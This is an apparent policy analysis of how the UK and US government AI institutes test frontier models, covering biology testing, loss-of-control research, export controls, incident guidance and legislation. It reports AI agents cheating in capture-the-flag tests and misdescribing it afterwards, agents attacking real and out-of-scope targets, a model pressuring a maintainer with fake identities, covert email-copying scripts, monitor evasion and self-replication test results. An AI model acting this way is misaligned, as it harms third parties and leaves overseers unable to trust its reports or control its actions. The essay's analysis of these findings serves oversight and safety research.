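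AISI could publish more about its laboratory studies without naming the tasks. The number of participants, the success rate in each group and the length of the study would not help an attacker, but would let other scientists judge whether the models helped participants. Governments could rely on outsiders with security clearance to check the remaining details. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that licensed private auditors enforce biological safeguards, with standards from NIST or CAISI to support them. Such auditors could also check unpublished test results.

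### Whether the work continued

In Britain, this testing clearly continued after AISI was renamed. The institute's 2023 mandate already included biology and chemistry, and it published its most detailed results on them in a December 2025 report, ten months after the renaming. A New York Times report carried by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, in May 2026 describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. That summer the institute was hiring for its chemistry and biology team, and its job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, had a September deadline. But the December report covered models released up to October 2025, and AISI has since been much more open about cyber-attack than about biology.

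The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, will instead begin with earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly in credits for using their models. AISI tests both companies' models, so it helps that the lab they are funding is separate from AISI.

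American testing for biological risk is much harder to track from public sources. CAISI's mandate covers biological and chemical weapons, and through the TRAINS Taskforce it can draw on the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. But its main public evaluations, which are of Chinese models, focus on cyber skills, general ability and censorship, and include no biology results comparable to AISI's.

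In 2025, a public pilot study at Los Alamos, one of the Energy Department's laboratories, compared employees with no laboratory experience who used an AI model to others who had only the internet. It had ten participants, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The June 2026 order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), did not fill the gap. It never mentions biology or chemistry, and even its section on crime concerns people who use AI to break into computers. SFist reports that the administration meanwhile cut some oversight of biological risks and some biodefense funding, and left important federal posts empty.

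CAISI has probably continued biological testing. It kept its mandate, its partners and its access to unreleased models, and much of that work would be secret under any president. But outsiders can't tell how many models the government has tested for biological risk since June 2025, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

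## Testing for loss of control

Security agencies usually start by asking who wants to attack, what the attackers can do and how to stop them. Loss of control involves no attacker. An AI agent goes beyond its task because of how a company trained it or how someone set the task, and nobody intends the result. Spying on hostile states does little about a fault in a friendly company's product. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source.

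Defending models against attackers may itself contribute to loss of control. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that the company suspected the cause was training the model to resist attackers' hidden instructions.

In ordinary security work, the closest thing to loss of control is an insider who misuses a valid password. AI control researchers treat a model much like an employee who might be untrustworthy, and look for ways to restrict and monitor it that would work even if its training had failed. Alignment researchers try to train the model to do what people intend. Security agencies can contribute more to control than to alignment.

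Kyle kept loss of control in the British mandate, and the AI Action Plan put part of it back into the American one. The two institutes differ far more in what they have published than in their mandates. AISI has published tests, tools and an account of its own failure, while CAISI appears to have published no evaluation of any model for loss of control.

### AISI's work before and after the renaming

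In August 2024, AISI announced plans for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. They would cover models more advanced than any that then existed and focus on loss of control and autonomy. In March 2025, less than a month after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, AISI outlined its technical approach to both misuse and loss of control.

Some of AISI's tests measure whether a model could escape human control if it tried. To copy itself, for example, a model would have to get hold of its own files, find a computer to run them on and keep the copy running. Testers can set these steps as separate exercises. AISI released RepliBench, a set of self-replication tests, in spring 2025. Its December 2025 trends report gave a success rate of over 60 per cent on self-replication tests, up from under 5 per cent two years earlier.

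These results came from controlled settings, and completing an exercise is easier than copying a model undetected in the real world. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that none of the models in the December report had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but eight months later AISI reported such behaviour.

Other tests measure how models act rather than what they are capable of. In November 2025 AISI described alignment tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It has also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. To find weaknesses, it has attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

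A model may also detect that it is being tested. AISI's engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of the operators.

AISI also supports outside researchers through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects, and new partners brought the programme's total funding to £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60, but some may be for later rounds. The total is more than three times what CAISI normally receives in a year for all its work.

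AISI's blog gives a rough measure of how its effort changed. Judging by titles and summaries, two or three of the 25 or so posts before the renaming were mainly about loss of control, compared with about 20 of the 70 or so since. This comparison counts a short announcement the same as a year's research, and a new institute has fewer results to publish. Still, the rise from about a tenth of the posts to more than a quarter makes it unlikely that the security label displaced work on loss of control.

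### Cheating in cyber tests

In July 2026 AISI published a study of cheating, which it defined as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The study used capture-the-flag challenges, and nobody told the models to cheat. AISI ran five models 475 times each. A language model monitor read the full record of every run and flagged any attempt to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found.

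All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The percentages in the table and the count for GPT-5.4 come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The other counts and the intervals are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating, out of 475 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11–18% |
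| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 6–11% |

In total, the models cheated in 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11 per cent. AISI treats the figures as minimums because its monitor could miss cases. The intervals are calculated as if every run were independent, so they are too narrow if AISI repeated the same tasks. The rates do not support the idea that more capable models cheat more, since Mythos Preview had the lowest rate. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

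A model that tries to cheat may have misunderstood the rules, so the attempt doesn't prove that it intended to deceive. AISI staff review transcripts by hand, and to their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the institute's published scores.

More worryingly, the models' own accounts did little to reveal the cheating. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In some cases a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A company that relied on asking its agents whether they had broken the rules would miss many violations.

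### The incident of July 2026

Within days of publishing the study, AISI had a more serious problem while comparing two cyber ranges. In 10 of 122 runs, which used seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

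Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 per cent), but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's, which is 21 per cent of its 43 runs. Sol's rate was 3 per cent (one of 35 runs), and the other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs.

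The 43 runs of Mythos 5 were not independent, because one agent left messages and material online that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, the 95 per cent interval would be 10 to 36 per cent. Counting actions is even less informative than counting runs, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter out dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat going beyond its limits as the only way to solve the task. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions.

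His criticism is fair, and AISI accepts much of it. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and it admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough. But the set-up doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

The incident therefore shows that an agent can deceive real people without anyone telling it to. It does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and tasks are usually easier. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, rightly warns against treating 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial AI.

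Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. According to the Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel uses a stricter definition, under which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert, so it could still stop its agents. But the behaviour had gone unnoticed for three days before that alert, which came from general network monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

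AISI has since begun adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It ran the Zero Energy tests, published in December, with the internet off, as Mathur notes. It also suspended testing of Mythos and reported the incident to the NCSC and the data protection regulator, according to Eastern Eye.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked

AISI's researchers then recreated the test as a simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real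 people.

The researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. The model's errors about who was real also all favoured the conclusion that let it continue.

This weakens a common defence of bad behaviour in simulations, that the model knew nobody would get hurt. If a model tends to reach that conclusion whether or not it is true, the behaviour is still evidence of a fault, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat it that way. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

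Anthropic did its own analysis and said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, a claim outsiders can't easily check. But the company agreed that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber tests.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated test

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. This time the internet was simulated too, so the model could not reach anyone real, but OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

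The rates are roughly two runs in seven for Astra and one in 16 for Sol. The percentages match 14 and 3 runs out of 48, though AISI may have used a different number of runs. If each model had 48 independent runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often requested permission first and got an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never requested permission. The ambiguous reply may explain some of Astra's attacks, although a person would be unlikely to read it as permission to attack strangers' software.

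OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

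Company and government testers could both be right, because a model can behave better on most tasks and worse in one type of situation. OpenAI concedes that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. This is a good argument for outside testing, since a developer may not think of the situation where its model fails.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. A model that detects a simulation might attack more freely because no one is at risk, or behave better because it thinks it is being tested. The models' written reasoning may become less useful for telling these cases apart. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra evaded monitoring in some tests where OpenAI instructed it to.

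### Guidance without published tests in the US

Tests before release can also miss problems that appear only in longer use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged during monitored use inside Anthropic. The institute therefore wants control to depend more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. The US government has gone in that direction in its public work, publishing advice on incidents instead of test results.

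On 16 October 2026 the renamed CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. Actions that follow instructions planted by an attacker don't count. The definition therefore covers the kind of incident that a mandate built around adversaries would miss. It is also broader than the UN panel's definition, because an incident counts even if people can stop the agent, as AISI did in July.

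The agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in a test's set-up, and to check that containment works before restarting them. They also advise companies to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing such tests. AISI had already released a toolkit for testing agents safely in August 2025, although the National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to help developers reduce the risks of AI agents.

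CAISI's known tests of agents concern hijacking by a hostile person, not loss of control. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, CAISI staff looked for ways an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models also measured hijacking. NIST's list of subjects for the TRAINS Taskforce doesn't include loss of control either.

CAISI may well have relevant results that it hasn't published. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST says the October practices draw on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. But it isn't publicly known whether the centre has run tests like AISI's, and if so on which models, or whether any company has reported a control incident to it.

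### Shelter or revival

Labelling this work as security may have protected it from politicians who had lost interest in "AI safety". Alternatively, governments may have neglected it under the new mandates until the incidents of 2026 forced them to return to it.

In Britain, the dates suggest that the July incident did not revive work on loss of control. AISI has published about 20 posts on the subject since the renaming, and about 16 of them came before it disclosed the incident. The Alignment Project announced its grants more than five months before that disclosure. It is harder to show that the label protected the work. AISI might have done much the same under its old name, since the subject was in its mandate both before and after the renaming and there is no sign that any minister wanted to drop it.

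The incidents affected how ministers described the institute. In August 2026 Narayan told The Indian Express that identifying such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". That matches the 2023 paper, but the 2025 announcement put much more emphasis on people who misuse AI.

The idea of a revival fits the US better, though not perfectly. The July 2025 Action Plan recommended research on control and preparation for AI incidents, and NIST held a workshop on incidents in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials had begun the work before the incidents but published their definition of a control incident only afterwards.

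Labelling this work as security may have helped, because an administration that had removed "safety" from the centre's name could still publish advice on incidents jointly with the NSA. The advice mainly covers how to contain an agent that misbehaves. CAISI has not announced a programme like the Alignment Project to research how to train agents not to misbehave.

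## Acting on the results: fixes, release decisions and legal powers

When a government test finds something dangerous, the developer can fix the fault, the government can delay or restrict the model, or a law can compel the company to act. AISI and CAISI depend almost entirely on developers fixing faults voluntarily. Neither can block a release, and Transformer points out that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

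### Repairs by the developer

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, known weaknesses and the tests it went through. These cards are the best public evidence of whether government testers gave a company anything useful. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

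The difference is striking, but the companies write the cards and choose what to include. OpenAI has publicly described CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent, so it doesn't always leave out the centre's work. But CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, and it seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before Anthropic took it offline, perhaps too late for the card. The cards are good evidence that AISI had more visible influence on these models, but much weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing.

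Listing a vulnerability on a card doesn't show that the developer fixed it. Someone would have to repeat the attack on the released version to find out. AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested by December 2025, which suggests that companies were fixing particular vulnerabilities while others remained. Companies also decide when to release their models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's tests.

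### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a model off the market without a new law. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and the company said it would disable both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 13 June). Trump had signed his order on voluntary early access to models only 11 days earlier.

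Americans lost access to the models too, even though export controls restrict what foreigners may receive. Anthropic sells access over the internet and may have had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes it to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for industry and security, also took part in the early discussions, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites.

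CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical abilities. On the Monday after the White House's first response, probably 15 June, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

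AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when its agents began attacking real targets. The government must therefore have lifted, relaxed or waived the controls for at least one foreign tester within six weeks.

It is unclear how much CAISI's tests contributed to the decision. Transformer concludes that they had little influence on the outcome. But CAISI seems to have tested the model just before the government acted, so its results might have prompted the initial concern even if politics determined everything after that. Either way, CAISI's scientists did not have much say, even though CAISI is part of the department that signed the decision.

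The government had no published standard for when a model was too dangerous to export. The June order had only just required the NSA to set a threshold, which would be classified. A rival company could not tell from public rules which ability would lead to controls on its model, or what it would have to change to get them lifted. Without a public standard, people with access to the president could influence these decisions by lobbying.

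A good argument for keeping some discretion is that officials can then act within days on evidence they could never publish. But the procedure need not be secret. The government could publish who decides, how soon they must review the decision and how a company can challenge it, without revealing the test questions.

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, again with little involvement from CAISI. It is unclear whether new test results or pressure from the company changed officials' minds. OpenAI waited for approval even though no American statute requires it for a new AI model and the government had no general power to demand it.

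### Britain's cyber bill

The British government is seeking its powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations. Since 2018, those regulations have placed security duties on operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, and on some digital services. The government's *Summary of the Bill* says these rules "do not cover the whole economy".

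Under the bill, a regulated organisation would have to notify its regulator and the NCSC of a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that the duty would cover significant security breaches that had not yet interrupted any service. Data centres and some technology providers would also have to warn any customers they think an incident has harmed.

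The AI provisions came late to the UK's cyber bill. In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Such a power might have resembled the American export controls. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament a milder plan in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Ministers were considering how the bill could help people identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk and learn from AI incidents, including those involving loss of control.

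The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and a consultation are to follow.

Commentators disagree about how far the amendment reaches. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. If a British energy company used an American model, she writes, the developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, Jack Miller describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or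 control" of an AI agent.

The secondary legislation may determine which of them is right. Ministers did not seem sure what the clause would cover. When Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons for an example, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

Smith fears that regulation will keep the best models out of Britain. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. Those figures show that developers sometimes put other markets ahead of Britain, but they can't measure the effect of a clause that wasn't yet law.

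Miller thinks the clause is too weak. When his company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own AI agents, it found them changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the defences stopped it. He says any report of such a near miss would be voluntary, because no incident followed. If he is right, the clause falls short of what Narayan said he was considering in October.

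A reporting duty also can't help if nobody notices what the agent did. The agents at HelmGuard misbehaved 50 to 100 steps into a task. Neal Swaelens, head of the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that a duty to report would work only if companies also monitored their agents as they ran. He added that much would depend on how the law defined "frontier" and "incident".

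Some peers wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience, because he thought a bill limited to 12 infrastructure sectors left out too much of the economy. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government resisted the single regulator. At the end of November, Burnham was still asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street.

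The bill was not yet law when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and it was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even on Smith's reading, ministers would reach a developer through the essential services that use its model, so a dangerous model that none of those services used could fall outside the law.

### The American bills after the midterms

The most detailed American proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would apply to developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* list their main duties:

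- publish a plan for managing the most severe risks
- disclose, before each release, which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it
- hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems
- report critical safety incidents to the government.

A company that broke the rules could have to pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from the model helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber-attack, or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. The definition would therefore cover loss of control and biological weapons, whereas the June order's scheme covers only cyber capability.

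CAISI would oversee the system with $100 million a year for three years. It would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. But Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. A damning audit could embarrass a company, or expose it to fines for ignoring its own plan, without stopping a release.

In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build models. Because of that provision, most Democrats did not support the draft, and Transformer thought it left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The sponsors turned to smaller bills. Eleven of them cleared the House science committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

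The AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's $20 million bill for CAISI, is far more modest than the draft. It would let the centre continue its present work and would require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The bill would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but it would not require companies to fix the problems the centre finds.

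The safety duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

The midterm elections changed those calculations. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and Democrats have little reason to hurry through a compromise they can soon rewrite. Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, widen incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which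 AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

She will still need Republican votes, because the Democrats fall short of the 60 senators usually needed to end debate on a bill and of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a policy roadmap that would give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but the proposal is not yet a bill.

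The companies have promised the White House some of what the draft act would require. Under the voluntary accord of 29 September, six of them are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December, much sooner than Congress is likely to require it. But the draft act would also require auditors to be licensed and allow companies to be fined, whereas a company that missed the accord's deadline would not be breaking the law.

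The accord also covers the issues that were easiest to agree on. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, had already said that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party auditing. The auditing deadline does not settle the much harder question of whether the government may stop a release.

### Whether the security framing gave tests more force

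Developers credit only AISI in their system cards, though both institutes have security mandates. AISI's larger staff and budget, and its freedom to publish, explain this difference better than the security framing does.

Officials justified the export controls on Anthropic on national security grounds, but the Commerce Department would have had the power to impose them even if CAISI had kept its old name. The national security framing helped officials to act but did little to make them act on the testers' findings.

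The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the best argument for treating AI risk as a security matter. Because ministers could present an AI agent's misbehaviour as a cyber risk, they could add a clause to a bill already before Parliament, which is much quicker than drafting a law on AI. The Hugging Face attack probably prompted the clause, and Miller writes that it is widely seen as the reason. But a cyber law protects particular services. If AISI found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the bill would be a poor tool for making the developer fix it.

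## Publishing results and answering to legislatures

Neither institute can order a developer to fix a fault, so publishing results is one of the few ways they can apply pressure. Customers can act on a published result, scientists can check it, and legislators can ask ministers about it. But a published result can also help an attacker, and a company that dislikes it can stop giving the institutes access to its models.

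### Ways to report a test

Full reports on named models are the easiest kind of publication to check. In its report on Zero Energy, its hardened test network, AISI disclosed a mistake that had made the test easier, so readers could give the score less weight. Full reports are least suitable for biology, where the test method itself may be dangerous to publish.

An institute can instead publish a summary without the dangerous details. The board that oversaw Huawei's testing centre did this every year and stated how much assurance it could give. Readers then have to trust whoever removed the details, unless an outsider with security clearance checks what was removed.

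By publishing results without naming the models, a tester can show how the technology is developing without embarrassing a company, which helps the tester keep its access. Raconteur reported in early 2026 that AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models, making 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to perform illicit tasks. It found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. A hospital choosing between two of those models would learn that both could fail, but could not tell from the anonymised results which was worse.

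A paragraph in the developer's system card reaches users when the model is released and can describe both the fault and its repair, but the developer decides what to include. In September 2026, ten members of Congress from both parties wrote that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. A company also chooses what to report about a government test, although the testers can contradict its account if they are free to publish.

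A confidential report to government can contain everything, including unfixed flaws and intelligence about who might exploit them. It suits models that are not yet public. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials followed the evidence, as happened when the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Testers can also be right to publish nothing for a while, for example until a developer has fixed a flaw. But outsiders then can't tell whether the testers found nothing, found something alarming or never looked.

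An AI institute could use these methods in sequence, reporting to the developer and the government immediately and to the public later. Security researchers likewise often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

### Counting the reports on named models

The table counts publications that an institute issued mainly to report its own tests of at least one named model. It excludes system cards, incident reports, guidance, and results for unnamed models. It does not list models tested only for comparison, and it counts a joint report once for each institute.

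| Published | Institute | Main models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Several capabilities, safeguards |
| December 2024 | Both | OpenAI o1 | Several capabilities |
| September 2025 | CAISI | Three DeepSeek models | Ability, security, censorship |
| November 2025 | AISI | Three Anthropic models | Alignment |
| Late 2025 or early 2026 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship |
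| April 2026 | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber |
| Spring 2026 | AISI | GPT-5.5 | Cyber |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability |
| May 2026 | AISI | Mythos Preview (newer version), GPT-5.5 | Cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI | Five OpenAI and Anthropic models | Cheating in tests |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Ability, security |
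| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | Cyber |
| After July 2026 | AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Attacks on real targets |
| September 2026 | AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks outside a test's scope |
| December 2026 | AISI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber |

These are minimum numbers, especially for AISI, which also tests named models in research papers. Raconteur counted only two detailed AISI evaluations by early 2026, both from late 2024. It presumably left out the November 2025 report because that covered the models' behaviour rather than their overall performance.

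AISI published two such reports in the 15 and a half months between its founding and its renaming in February 2025. It published four in the next 15 and a half months, and another six between then and 1 December 2026. The increase depends on the periods compared, though, because the number fell from two in the three months before the renaming to none in the three months after.

CAISI published two reports in the 18 months before June 2025 and five in the 18 months after. Both earlier reports assessed American models, while all five later ones assessed Chinese models and used American ones only for comparison. CAISI therefore seems to have stopped publishing separate reports on American models long before the White House intervened in June 2026. It is too early to judge the effect of the second American renaming, in the autumn of 2026. No report on a named model is known from the two months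 before or after it.

AISI's reports also became narrower. The two from 2024 each covered several fields, including biology. Of the ten since the renaming, six are about cyber-attack and four about how models behave. None gives results for biology or chemistry. Caution is a likely reason for the omission, since AISI still publishes biology results elsewhere without naming the models.

### The Trends Report and AISI's blog

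Most of those biology results appeared in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It combines two years of tests to show how fast abilities and safeguards are changing, but does not name the models. The report is therefore useful to a minister deciding how urgently to prepare, but much less useful for choosing which model to buy. AISI withheld model names even before it adopted the security label. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours.

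The government called the report "inaugural", which suggests a series, but no second edition appears to have followed within a year. Readers would notice if a regular report was late or dropped a chapter, but they might not notice if AISI stopped covering a subject in its occasional blog posts.

In 2026 AISI came to report on named models mainly through its blog, sometimes within days of a model's announcement. It was equally open about its own mistakes in the July incident.

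### Information law and committees in Britain

The public can also ask for what AISI doesn't publish. As part of a government department, the institute is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which normally gives it 20 working days to answer a request. Several exemptions could cover its work:

- Section 23 covers information that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them. It is absolute, so officials do not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure.
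- Section 24 covers other information that the government must withhold to safeguard national security. Officials have to weigh the public interest.
- Section 41 covers information that someone gave in confidence, if disclosing it would be a breach they could sue over. A developer's unreleased model details could qualify.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information that would harm commercial interests if disclosed, again subject to the public interest.

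Someone whose request fails can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

The renaming did not change any of this. But section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that relate to GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, so the more closely AISI works with either, the more of its records it can withhold without weighing the public interest. Where AISI sits in government matters even more, because the act does not apply to GCHQ at all. If the government had put AISI inside GCHQ, the public would have had no right to request its records.

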